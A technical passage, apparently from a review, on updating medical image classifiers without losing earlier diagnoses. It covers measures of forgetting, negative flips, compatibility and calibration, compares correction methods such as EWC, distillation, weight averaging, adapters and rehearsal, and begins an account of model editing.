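Chaudhry and colleagues measure both forgetting and intransigence, the failure to learn new material. To measure intransigence, they train a reference model on all the data at once and subtract the updated model's accuracy on the new task from the reference model's. Kemker and colleagues also compared models against a network trained on all the data at once, and found that even methods designed to prevent forgetting performed well below it. A manufacturer that has deleted the old images can't train such a reference model.

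*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a different objection, that average forgetting counts confusion between similar classes as forgetting. If an update adds a diagnosis that looks like an old one, the task becomes harder, and performance on the old diagnosis would drop somewhat even if the model had forgotten nothing. The objection is fair for that kind of update but weaker for a correction that leaves the list of diagnoses unchanged. In both cases, a drop means that more patients with the old disease get the wrong diagnosis.

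Averaging over classes is a bigger problem. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measure each class separately:

forgetting of a class = (accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) ÷ accuracy when first learned

A value of 1 means complete loss. In the melanoma example, forgetting relative to the old version is 0.33 for melanoma and −0.02 for benign lesions.

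Tamajo and colleagues examined 1,200 updates in which networks learned new classes of everyday photographs. They used rehearsal, which mixes stored old images into the new training data, and kept an equal share of images from every old class. The gap between the most and least forgotten class still averaged between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the image collection and the update. The more forgotten half of the classes lost about a quarter more of their original accuracy than the other half, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. In 12% of the updates, the least forgotten class improved slightly.

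A maker can't reliably predict which class will lose the most accuracy. Earlier work proposed that old classes resembling the new ones are forgotten most. Tamajo and colleagues found a moderate correlation between similarity and forgetting at the first update, but it averaged only 0.25 at the second update on the harder image collection. The differences between classes may be smaller after a correction on a few dozen images, but the maker still has to test every diagnosis to find out.

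### Cases the old version got right

Two versions can have the same accuracy and fail on different patients. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The measure is:

negative flip rate = cases newly wrong ÷ all test cases

In the melanoma example, the negative flip rate is 26 ÷ 1,000, or 2.6%. The positive flip rate, the share of cases that went from wrong to right, is 3.1%. The difference between the two is the half-point rise in accuracy. An accuracy report gives only that difference, so a correction that changed five answers would look the same as one that changed 57.

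Some flips happen without any intended change. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Starting from the old version's weights did not prevent flips. A maker who retrains from scratch can train two copies the same way to see how many flips come from chance alone.

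The negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's error rate, which makes an accurate model look stable even when its few errors are all new ones. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

Two versions with unrelated errors would have a relative rate of 1. The relative rate is 0.30 for the whole melanoma example. For the 50 melanomas alone, the negative flip rate is 32% and the relative rate is 0.89, so the new version preserves the old one's correct melanoma diagnoses barely better than an unrelated classifier with the same error rate would. The overall negative flip rate of 2.6% doesn't show this because it counts a newly missed melanoma and a new false alarm equally.

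Checking only the uncertain cases would miss some flips. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but uncertainty did not reliably separate them from the rest. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), adding classes shrinks the margins between them, so even a confident correct answer can flip if the boundary shifts slightly.

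Flips matter to clinicians because they learn from experience when to trust a program. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, discuss an existing measure of how much of that experience remains valid:

backward trust compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

After the correction, the skin classifier still correctly classified 874 of the 900 cases it had got right before, or 97%. For melanoma, the figure was 29 of 45, or 64%, so a dermatologist who had come to rely on the program's correct melanoma calls would lose more than a third of them.

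Like the negative flip rate, this measure depends on where the maker sets the threshold. Ötles and colleagues give an example in which both versions rank every sick patient above every healthy one, yet compatibility is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the new threshold. Their alternative looks at pairs made up of one sick and one healthy patient:

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions order correctly ÷ pairs the old version ordered correctly

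In another of their examples, the old version orders 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new version orders 28 correctly. The new version still gets 25 of the original 26 right, so compatibility is 25 ÷ 26.

The AUC is the share of all such pairs that a model orders correctly, so the old and new AUCs together limit how many correctly ordered pairs the new version can reverse. When the new AUC is at least as high as the old one, and both are above 0.5, compatibility is at least (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC. If the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the new version must keep at least 91% of the pairs the old version ordered correctly, but it may have reversed the other 9%. Ötles and colleagues tested their measure on models that predict deaths in intensive care, but the same arithmetic applies to image scores.

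### Sensitivity by diagnosis and by patient group

Sensitivity (the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags), calculated separately for each diagnosis, shows the melanoma loss most directly. A fall in sensitivity doesn't by itself prove forgetting. The correction may have lowered every score a little, so that some melanomas fall below the threshold even though they still rank above most moles. In the example, specificity rose from 90.0% to 92.1% as sensitivity fell, which fits that explanation in part. The maker can lower the threshold until specificity is back at 90.0% and count how many of the newly missed melanomas the model flags again. The rest are melanomas that the new version ranks too low.

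Sensitivity for a diagnosis can also hold steady overall while it falls for some patients. Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on five groups of diseases in turn and compared the sexes:

sensitivity gap = sensitivity in men − sensitivity in women, averaged over the diseases

On one of the two datasets, a classifier trained on all 12 diseases at once had a gap of 0.008. After five rounds of updates, two methods had almost the same AUC, 0.68 and 0.69, but one had a gap of 0.028 and the other had a gap of 0.001. A maker who compared only the AUCs would have no reason to prefer the one with the smaller gap.

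However, a classifier can have a small gap between groups and still perform poorly. Plain fine-tuning also ended with a gap of 0.002, but its AUC was 0.55, close to guessing, and Ceccon and colleagues rightly set that result aside. The gap between patients under 20 and those over 60 was 0.148 in the classifier trained on everything at once. It was smaller after every kind of sequential update, but all of those updates gave a lower AUC. Groups can become more equal because the better-served one has lost more. Averaging over diseases can also hide gaps, because one that favours men for one disease can cancel one that favours women for another. Reporting each group's sensitivity for each disease, before and after the update, avoids both problems, but the table is long and many of its cells cover few patients.

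### When the scores change meaning

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a melanoma probability of about 0.8, about 80% should have melanoma. To measure the error, a maker sorts patients into bands by predicted probability and calculates:

calibration error = average, over the bands, of |mean predicted probability − share who have the disease|, weighted by the number of patients in each band

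Calibration doesn't measure how well a model separates patients who have a disease from those who don't. A program that gave all 1,000 patients in the example a melanoma probability of 0.05 would have no calibration error, but it would be useless. The AUC can miss calibration errors because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a correction doubled or halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the same threshold would flag a different set of patients.

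Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial product that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, among other things. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an older and a newer version on X-rays from the same 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, while the median score rose much more, from 0.35 to 0.61. Only 280 of the people (10.3%) had a positive laboratory test, so the scores can't be read as probabilities of tuberculosis.

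| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

At the same threshold, the newer version found 17 more people with tuberculosis and sent 570 more for laboratory tests. A screening programme with limited laboratory capacity could run out of tests. When Codlin and colleagues reset the threshold to restore the old sensitivity, the two versions performed about equally well, and the higher AUC made no practical difference at that sensitivity. Lunit's users had no warning that they might need to reset the threshold, since developers have given little guidance on what changes between versions. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products*, an earlier evaluation of two rival products, also found that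 one threshold could give different sensitivities in successive versions. It recommends evaluating each version as if it were a new product.

The Lunit results also show that dividing patients into groups can leave too few cases to judge a change. Among older men who had previously had tuberculosis, the AUC clearly improved, from 0.63 to 0.72. Among younger women with the same history, it fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but only three of those 54 women had tuberculosis, so the fall may be due to chance.

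### Learning, potential and retention

All of these comparisons depend on using the same test images. Over several years the images have to be updated, because patients and equipment change and a test set that developers use repeatedly stops being a fair test. Once both the model and the test set have changed, a higher score may be due to a better model or easier images.

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, offer three measures to separate the two. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper is not FDA policy. Each measure uses scores such as the AUC, from particular pairings of model and dataset:

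learning = new model on new data − old model on new data

potential = old model on old data − old model on new data

retention = weighted average of the new model's scores on all earlier datasets

Learning compares the old and new models on the same data, so it measures the improvement due to the change in the model. Potential is how much performance would have dropped on the new data if the maker had left the model unchanged. It shows how much harder the new data are, and is negative if they are easier. Retention measures performance on the old data, with more weight on recent datasets.

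Suppose a classifier and its update have these AUCs:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Updated model | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Learning is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14, and potential is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Retention is 0.72, the updated model's score on the only earlier dataset. A maker who tested each model only on the data of its own time would report 0.85 and then 0.84, and the product would look stable. That reported change always equals learning minus potential, here 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01, so it doesn't include the updated model's score on old data. The update almost made up for the new data being harder, but performance on the old data fell by 0.13.

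Retention is a score, so it shows a loss only when compared with the old model's score on the same images. A retention of 0.72 is alarming here because the old model scored 0.85. If the old model had scored 0.70, the same retention would mean the update had helped. A maker should report retention next to the old model's score on the old data, or report backward transfer, which here is 0.72 − 0.85 = −0.13.

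Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays from two public collections, using a model that classified patients as having a disease or not. They defined populations by the collection an image came from and the type of X-ray detector, then simulated a gradual change from one population to another. They trained a ResNet-18 and then updated it four times. Each round had 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease, and each new dataset kept some patients from the one before. They repeated the whole experiment 25 times and measured performance by AUC.

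In the scenario with one gradual shift, performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared, and learning followed it closely, as expected in a model free to adapt. Burgon and colleagues then ran the same shift with every layer frozen except the last. Performance declined steadily over the four updates, while retention again stayed fairly stable. Learning fell short of potential at every update, so the cause was a failure to adapt to the new patients rather than a loss of old ability. A maker who saw only the declining scores might have blamed forgetting and restricted the weights further, which would have made performance worse.

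The remaining scenario used data from three populations in turn. Potential and learning rose sharply at the first and third updates, when a new population arrived, and fell at the second and fourth. Performance was best at the second update, where potential was lowest, which suggests that easier test images accounted for much of that result. At the third update, performance dipped while retention rose.

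These results show that, under controlled conditions, the measures can separate changes in the model from changes in the data. They show less about catastrophic forgetting, because Burgon and colleagues describe no scenario in which retention collapsed. Successive datasets overlapped, so each update retrained the model on some of its earlier patients, which probably helped retention. A correction trained only on errors lacks this overlap. The datasets also had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, which removes the effect of a changing disease rate, and an AUC over all patients can hide a loss of performance in a subgroup.

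A maker who has kept every old model version and test set can easily calculate these measures. DIDSR, the FDA division where Burgon and colleagues work, publishes a program called VIGILANT that needs only a table listing the model version, the dataset version and the score. A maker could use sensitivity to melanoma as the score, then run the program again for each of the other diagnoses.

### How much old data should count

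Older datasets have less weight in retention. Each earlier dataset's weight is proportional to e^(−λt), where t is the number of updates between it and the most recent earlier dataset, and the weights add up to one. Burgon and colleagues set λ to 0.5 throughout. After a fourth update, the four earlier datasets have weights of 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%, from newest to oldest.

If the model scores 0.85 on the three newer datasets but has dropped from 0.85 to 0.60 on the original one, retention is 0.82. The loss of 0.25 on the original patients lowers retention by less than 0.03. The formula also discounts older data by the number of updates, not by years, so four updates in four months discount the original data as heavily as four updates over four years.

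Discounting old images makes sense when they represent something that no longer exists, such as a scanner that every hospital has scrapped, but it is unsafe when similar patients still come in for care. Burgon and colleagues likewise say that retention matters when earlier datasets still represent part of the population the device is meant for, and they allow other weights for sudden changes. A dataset's age is a poor guide to whether it is still relevant. A small clinic may keep an old machine for 15 years, and a rare cancer may appear only in the original dataset because that was the largest one the maker ever collected.

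Most of the skin classifier's patients may still come from clinics with older dermatoscopes rather than the new one, so images from those clinics should keep full weight however many updates follow. Weighting each dataset by its share of current patients would be better than weighting by age, but a rare cancer would still have almost no influence on the overall score. For a diagnosis that the model must not lose, the maker can ignore the weights and use the lowest score on any dataset that is still relevant.

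## Correcting a model by training it further

Makers who correct a classifier by training it further differ mainly in what they kept from the original training. Some have only the old weights, while others still have every image. The less they kept, the more they rely on indirect ways to preserve the classifier's performance on the original diagnoses.

### Plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning needs only the old model and an edit set. It is quick and usually fixes the errors it targets, but its loss does not include performance on the other diagnoses.

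Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Batch-Norm statistics in addressing catastrophic forgetting*, measured forgetting on mammograms. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort breast density into four categories on 103,890 images from many institutions, then fine-tuned it on 8,603 images from another hospital. They scored it by kappa, which measures agreement with a radiologist beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Before fine-tuning, kappa was 0.67 at the original institutions and 0.56 at the new hospital. Fine-tuning lowered kappa at the original institutions to 0.16. A model trained on both collections at once scored 0.67 on each, so one network could handle both, and the loss came from learning them one after the other.

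The order of the datasets also matters. In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the same group trained a model on data from the single hospital first and the many institutions second, and it forgot less. They suggest that the model learned features from the larger, more varied second dataset that still worked at the first hospital. An edit set is small and narrow, so a correction is unlikely to get this benefit.

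### Penalties on moving the weights

One remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its old weights:

loss = loss on the edit set + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of (current weight − old weight)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no images, only a second copy of the weights, but it penalizes changes to all weights equally. A λ large enough to protect the weights that matter for old diagnoses therefore also blocks harmless changes to the rest.

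Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), charges more for moving the weights that earlier learning depends on. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the loss, which for a correction is:

loss = loss on the edit set + (λ/2) × sum over i of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

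Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ,old is its value in the old version. Squaring the difference makes the cost the same in both directions and steeper the further the weight moves. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average over old images of (slope of log p with respect to θᵢ)²

In this formula, p is the probability that the old version gives to the correct diagnosis. Fᵢ is large if a small change to weight i would noticeably affect p. The maker computes Fᵢ once, while the old images still exist, and afterwards needs only one stored number per weight.

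*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the statistical reasoning behind EWC. EWC treats the old loss as a bowl with its lowest point at the old weights, and F describes how steep the sides are. It therefore approximates the missing term for the old cases, using only the shape of the loss at that point. This can be enough on simple images. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication with the same title as the original, Loke, Quadri and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits that they had rotated or whose pixels they had rearranged. EWC reduced forgetting significantly compared with plain training, but the model learned the new digits slightly less well.

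### When error cases pull harder than the penalty

The two-weight classifier from earlier shows what EWC adds and where it breaks. The diseased patient (the old case) has features (1, 0.5), the healthy one (the new case) has (0.5, 1), and both score 1.5 at the old weights. The importance values work out at 0.033 for the first weight and 0.008 for the second, so EWC steers the change towards the second weight, which matters less to the diseased patient. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the result depends on λ:

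| λ | New case (healthy) | Old case (diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.25, right | −1.30, wrong |
| 20 | −0.67, right | 0.23, right |
| 60 | 0.29, wrong | 0.79, right |

The model classifies both patients correctly only if λ is between about 13 and 43. With the plain penalty, the range is 0.27 to 0.42, which is proportionally much narrower, so weighting by importance does help. But the maker can find the right range only by testing on labelled old cases, which makes the method less useful because it is meant for people who don't have those cases.

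At the old weights, the EWC penalty and its slope are both zero, so the first training step is the same as in plain fine-tuning. After that, the penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the weight settles where λFᵢ times the distance it has moved equals the size of the error cases' gradient for that weight. Misclassified images have large gradients, so they move the weights a long way. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) derives a formula for the forgetting that results from an EWC update. The new gradient appears twice in the formula, so doubling it quadruples the forgetting if everything else stays equal.

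Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives the least protection to the diagnoses the old version was most confident about. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that the importance of an output weight contains the factor (p − y)², where p is the model's probability for a diagnosis and y is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. When the model is confident and right, this factor is close to zero for every diagnosis. If the diseased patient had scored 4.5 instead of 1.5 with the same features, both importance values would have been about 275 times smaller. A confident diagnosis has to change more before it becomes wrong, but EWC does little to slow that change. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside medicine, in which computing F after training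 had finished left the penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the main loss, so it had no effect.

Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of every score when computing F. A confident, correct diagnosis then counts as badly wrong, so the weights that produced it get high importance. This method clearly beat ordinary EWC on everyday photographs.

EWC also doesn't account for how weights interact. In the example, raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 2 would bring the healthy patient's score down to 0 and leave the diseased patient's at exactly 1.5. EWC penalizes each change separately, so it discourages this harmless combination. A penalty based on the full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, would allow it, but the matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries. These weaknesses may explain why Liu and colleagues,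 correcting real errors in medical classifiers, found EWC about as damaging as plain fine-tuning.

### The averages inside the network

Some of what a network loses isn't in its trained weights at all. ResNets and many other convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature inside the network:

output = γ × (feature − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β

Training adjusts γ and β by gradient steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance σ² are running averages that the network records during training and then uses on new patients. In the mammogram experiments, each batch of 32 images replaced a tenth of the running average. Less than 1% of the old value remained after 44 batches, and one pass through the new hospital's training images took about 190 batches. The network then rescaled the original institutions' mammograms with the new hospital's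 averages.

An EWC penalty can't prevent this, because it covers only trained weights. That probably explains why Gupta and colleagues found EWC ineffective at every strength they tried while the averages came from the new hospital. When they kept the old averages, both during fine-tuning and in use, EWC worked much better:

| Training | Kappa, original institutions | Kappa, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
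| Original institutions only | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| EWC on all layers, λ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| EWC on all layers, λ = 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| EWC on γ and β only, λ = 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Both collections at once | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With λ at 1, the model forgot almost nothing and closed a little over half of the gap at the new hospital. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low score at λ = 100,000 to a penalty so strong that the model couldn't learn, but a model that learned nothing should have stayed at 0.56.

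The best λ also varied widely. When Gupta and colleagues moved a model between two makes of mammography machine instead of between institutions, the best value was 0.005, 200 times smaller, and gave a kappa of 0.60 on the old machine and 0.67 on the new one. They chose λ by looking at results on both datasets, which a model's maker couldn't do without the old images.

A maker can instead keep separate averages and separate values of γ and β for each site, and freeze everything else. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind for brain scans. The old site's diagnoses can't change, because nothing that produces them has changed. But, as with separate versions of the model, the software needs a record of which site each image came from, and the frozen filters can't be trained to detect new features. Separate averages also don't help with an error that occurs at every site,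 such as missing a rare variant of a disease. Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they have no stored averages that training could overwrite or that a maker could keep for each site.

### Copying the old version's answers

Distillation holds the model's answers in place and leaves its weights free to move. The maker runs the old version alongside the new one, shows both the same images and penalises any difference:

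loss = loss on the edit set + μ × average difference between the two versions' probabilities

Here μ is the strength of the penalty, not a batch average. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The images need no labels because the old version's predictions serve as the targets.

Distillation depends heavily on which images the maker chooses. Some versions of the method reuse the new training images, but in a correction those are the ones the old version got wrong, so copying its answers on them would teach the new version the same errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that gives more weight to images the old version classified correctly. A maker could go further and leave out the known errors. Unlabelled images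 from the old scanners would also work, as long as the old version classifies most of them correctly.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A maker who has already fine-tuned a model can undo part of the change:

averaged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × corrected weights

In the two-weight example, averaging the old weights with the weights from three steps of plain fine-tuning (α = 0.3) gives the healthy patient a score of −0.13 and the diseased patient a score of 0.20, so the model classifies both correctly. Deep networks are not linear like this model, so averaging two good networks can produce a poor one.

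Schumann and colleagues tested averaging on classifiers that sort short texts, such as requests to a voice assistant. Their old model was 81.8% accurate. Retraining a general language model on the old and new data together raised accuracy to 83.4%, but 3.3% of the test cases were negative flips. Starting the retraining from the old weights reduced this to 2.8%, and averaging the result with the old weights reduced it to 1.4%, with accuracy still at 83.4%. EWC and distillation did about as well, at 1.6% and 1.5%. But the strength of EWC or distillation has to be set before training, so each new value requires another training run. With averaging, a maker can try many values of α on a finished model.

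Averaging worked only when the two models were close together. The model retrained from the general starting point was three times as far from the old one, and most mixtures of those two were inaccurate. When Schumann and colleagues added a new topic to a news classifier, averaging produced no fewer flips than ordinary retraining. They trained every new model on old and new data together. Averaging after training on errors alone is a harder test, because the corrected model may no longer recognize a diagnosis at all.

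### Twelve methods that store no patient images

*Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (Verma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve methods that keep no old images. The main test used 108,309 retinal scans. The model first learned to tell normal eyes from abnormal blood vessel growth, then to recognize diabetic swelling, and finally drusen, small deposits under the retina. Training on everything at once gave an average accuracy of 90.8%. Plain fine-tuning gave 33.3%, because the final model called every scan drusen, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gave 31.5%.

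Brain-inspired replay scored highest of the twelve methods, at 62.0%. It trains a second network to generate imitations of old data and mixes them with the new images. But the final model correctly classified only 10.5% of images from the first group of diagnoses, against 97.1% from the last. Gradient projection memory, which restricts the direction of each training step, had the opposite problem, with 90.7% on the first group and 1.7% on the second. On slides of colon tissue, brain-inspired replay fell to 35.2%. The best method there adds separate components for each group of diagnoses, and it scored 66.8%.

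Adding diagnoses is an especially hard update, so these figures probably overstate the loss from a small correction. But they show that a method's average accuracy, or its success on one kind of image, is weak evidence that it will preserve accuracy on a particular diagnosis.

### Pretrained backbones and adapters

More recent work starts from a large network that has already learned general features from millions of images. The maker freezes this backbone and trains only small added parts called adapters. In a vision transformer, an adapter can sit beside the small network (MLP) in each layer:

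output = MLP(x) + ReLU(x W_down) W_up

The matrix W_down compresses the layer's input x to a short list of numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W_up expands the list back to the length of x. Only these two matrices and the output layer change during training.

Freezing the backbone preserves its general features but not the model's diagnoses, because every image passes through the same adapters, and further training changes them. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) took models that answer questions about medical images and trained them on one dataset, then another. A model with LoRA, a common type of adapter, lost more than half of its original accuracy. Their own design, which sends each input to only a few of its specialised adapters, lost about 5%.

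*Bi-CRCL* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two sets of adapters on one frozen vision transformer. The fast set trains freely on each new group of diagnoses. The slow set then moves 1% of the way towards the fast set's values (weight averaging with α = 0.99). Both sets make a prediction, and the system uses the more confident one, or a weighted mix if they disagree strongly.

The output layer comes from a formula instead of gradient steps:

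W = (HᵀH + βI)⁻¹ HᵀY

H has a row of features for each image, Y marks each image's diagnosis, and I is the identity matrix. The small number β keeps the weights in W from growing too large. HᵀH and HᵀY are sums over images, so the maker can add each new image's contribution to the stored sums and then delete the image. As long as the features stay fixed, W is exactly the same as if the output layer had been trained on all the images at once. In Bi-CRCL the adapters keep changing the features, so the stored sums slowly go out of date, though the 1% rule limits this for the slow set.

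Wu and colleagues tested the method on five collections, adding diagnoses in four to six groups and storing no images. These are the accuracies after the last group:

| Collection | Plain fine-tuning | Bi-CRCL | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 10.4% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Blood cells | 14.5% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Skin lesions | 17.9% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Four mixed datasets | 5.7% | 69.7% | 73.6% |
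| Covid-19 CT and X-ray | 10.5% | 88.2% | 92.4% |

The gap to training on all the data is two to six points, far smaller than in the 2023 comparison. Much of this improvement seems to come from keeping the model fixed. When Wu and colleagues left the fast set out of the final predictions, performance fell by less than one point on each of the three datasets where they tried it.

The choice of backbone mattered more. A backbone pretrained on chest X-rays reached only 70.8% on the Covid-19 images and 32.8% on skin lesions. One pretrained on many kinds of biomedical images matched the general backbone on Covid-19 but reached only 53.6% on skin lesions. Medical pretraining doesn't necessarily make a backbone safer to update.

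None of these tests involved correcting a model's errors. Wu and colleagues warn that the method may do worse when a new group has few training images, and an edit set may have only a few dozen. A new output layer also won't separate the missed melanomas from harmless moles if the frozen features don't distinguish them.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal includes stored old images in every training batch. This directly restores the missing term in the loss, which then rises as soon as the model starts to get worse at an old diagnosis. The old images can come from the anchor set.

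Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, showed that keeping a small memory of past images can be enough to reduce forgetting. They trained a network to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans from one make of scanner, then gave it a stream of labelled scans that gradually changed to three other makes. The memory held 128 images, chosen to vary in visual style. They measured performance with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 1 for a perfect match. On the second make of scanner, which had the fewest training images, the final network scored 0.726 with no protection against forgetting, 0.738 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), 0.746 with a memory that replaced images at random, and 0.762 with the varied memory. Halving the memory to 64 images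 led to some forgetting.

The unprotected network's score on its original scanner fell only slightly, from 0.797 to 0.781, whereas the mammogram model's performance had collapsed. The gradual change of scanners probably helped, because the stream still contained old scans alongside the new ones, much like the overlapping datasets that Burgon and colleagues used.

A second experiment, on finding lung nodules in CT scans, showed the limits of choosing images by style. The last source had smaller nodules, 6.0 mm across on average against 8.3 mm. On that source, the best style-based memory scored 0.355 in average precision (a measure of how reliably a detector finds and ranks nodules), while the random memory scored 0.394. The style-based method selects images by their appearance, so it can miss changes in the disease. A maker choosing anchors should therefore vary the diagnoses and stages of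 disease as well as the scanners.

A network can also memorise the stored images without keeping the ability to classify similar ones. When Wu and colleagues added a store of up to 400 old images to Bi-CRCL, accuracy on the Covid-19 collection fell from 88.2% to 86.1%, and they suspect the network overfitted to the stored images. Even a balanced store doesn't protect all classes equally, as Tamajo and colleagues found with everyday photographs.

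A manufacturer that can't keep images may be able to keep features from one of the network's inner layers and rehearse on those, a method Kumari and colleagues call latent replay. The layers that compute these features have to stay frozen, or the stored features will no longer match the ones the network produces.

### Full retraining

Full retraining uses all the old and new images together. Researchers use it as the reference point because its loss includes every case, so the gap between it and another method shows how much performance suffers without the old images. It also takes the most computing time and storage, and raises the most privacy problems.

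However, the loss is an average, so a model can have a low loss while still missing a rare disease. In the retinal test by Verma and colleagues, the model trained on everything got 99% of the first group and 97% of the diabetic swelling cases right, but only 75% of the drusen cases. Drusen made up 8% of the training images, and an edit set makes up far less. If a maker adds 36 missed cancers to 20,000 other images, the cancers make up less than 0.2% of the total, so the maker may need to give them extra weight. Liu and colleagues found that full retraining fixed only four of eight errors on one liver task and lowered test accuracy by 11.35 points on another.

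Full retraining can also turn correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Schumann and colleagues retrained models on three text datasets after adding more data of the same kind. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points, but 3.0% to 3.4% of test cases were negative flips, which the old model classified correctly and the new one did not. Starting from the old weights reduced negative flips to between 1.6% and 2.8%.

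Joint training, which uses all the data at once, isn't always the most accurate method either. When Wu and colleagues joined their five collections into one sequence, Bi-CRCL reached 75.0% and joint training reached 71.7%. They think the jointly trained model overfitted to quirks of the individual collections. In the lung nodule experiment, rehearsal scored 0.750 on the first scanner and joint training scored 0.716, but the joint model's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance.

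### Choosing by what is left

The maker of the skin classifier has 800 anchor images, so rehearsal is the natural choice. It can start from the old weights, show the 36 missed cancers more often than their number would suggest, and then average the result with the old version. The retention set can decide how much of the old version to keep. A maker with less to work with has weaker options:

| What the maker still has | What to try first | Main risk |
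|---|---|---|
| All the old images | Full retraining from the old weights, with extra weight on the edit set, then averaging | New errors on cases the old version got right |
| A few hundred old images | Rehearsal, then averaging | Losing diagnoses with few stored examples |
| Stored features, or sums of them | A frozen backbone with a new output layer | Frozen features that can't separate the error cases |
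| No old images, but new unlabelled ones from the old scanners | Distillation on those images | Copying the old version's unknown errors |
| Only the old version | A weight penalty or averaging, after collecting labelled images to test for loss | A penalty too weak to hold, or too strong to allow the fix |

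## Correcting a model by editing chosen layers

The methods described so far train a model on its errors and use old images, old answers or penalties to preserve its other diagnoses. Model editing changes only a few chosen weights to alter particular outputs, without general retraining. X-Edit, the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, applies model editing to medical vision transformers and calculates the new weights from a formula. The paper claims a mathematical guarantee that the correction fixes the targeted errors without disturbing established diagnoses, but the actual guarantee is much narrower than this wording suggests.

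### From facts to images

Researchers first developed model editing for large language models, which contain false and outdated facts and cost too much to retrain for each one. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe two early methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023). Both treat the small network inside each layer as a lookup table. Given text about the Eiffel Tower, the network's first weight matrix produces a list of numbers that works as a key. Its second matrix turns the key into a value, another list, which carries the fact that the tower is in Paris. To change the fact, an editor changes the second matrix so that the same key gives a different value. In its simplest form, ROME's change to that matrix is:

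change = (wanted value − current value) × keyᵀ ÷ (key · key)

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product has the same shape as the weight matrix. This is the smallest change that produces the wanted value exactly, but it does not protect other facts that pass through the same matrix. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AlphaEdit* that MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once, adds a penalty for altering the values of a sample of other facts. Their method, also called AlphaEdit, replaces the penalty with a strict limit on the directions in which the weights can move. X-Edit takes its formula from AlphaEdit.

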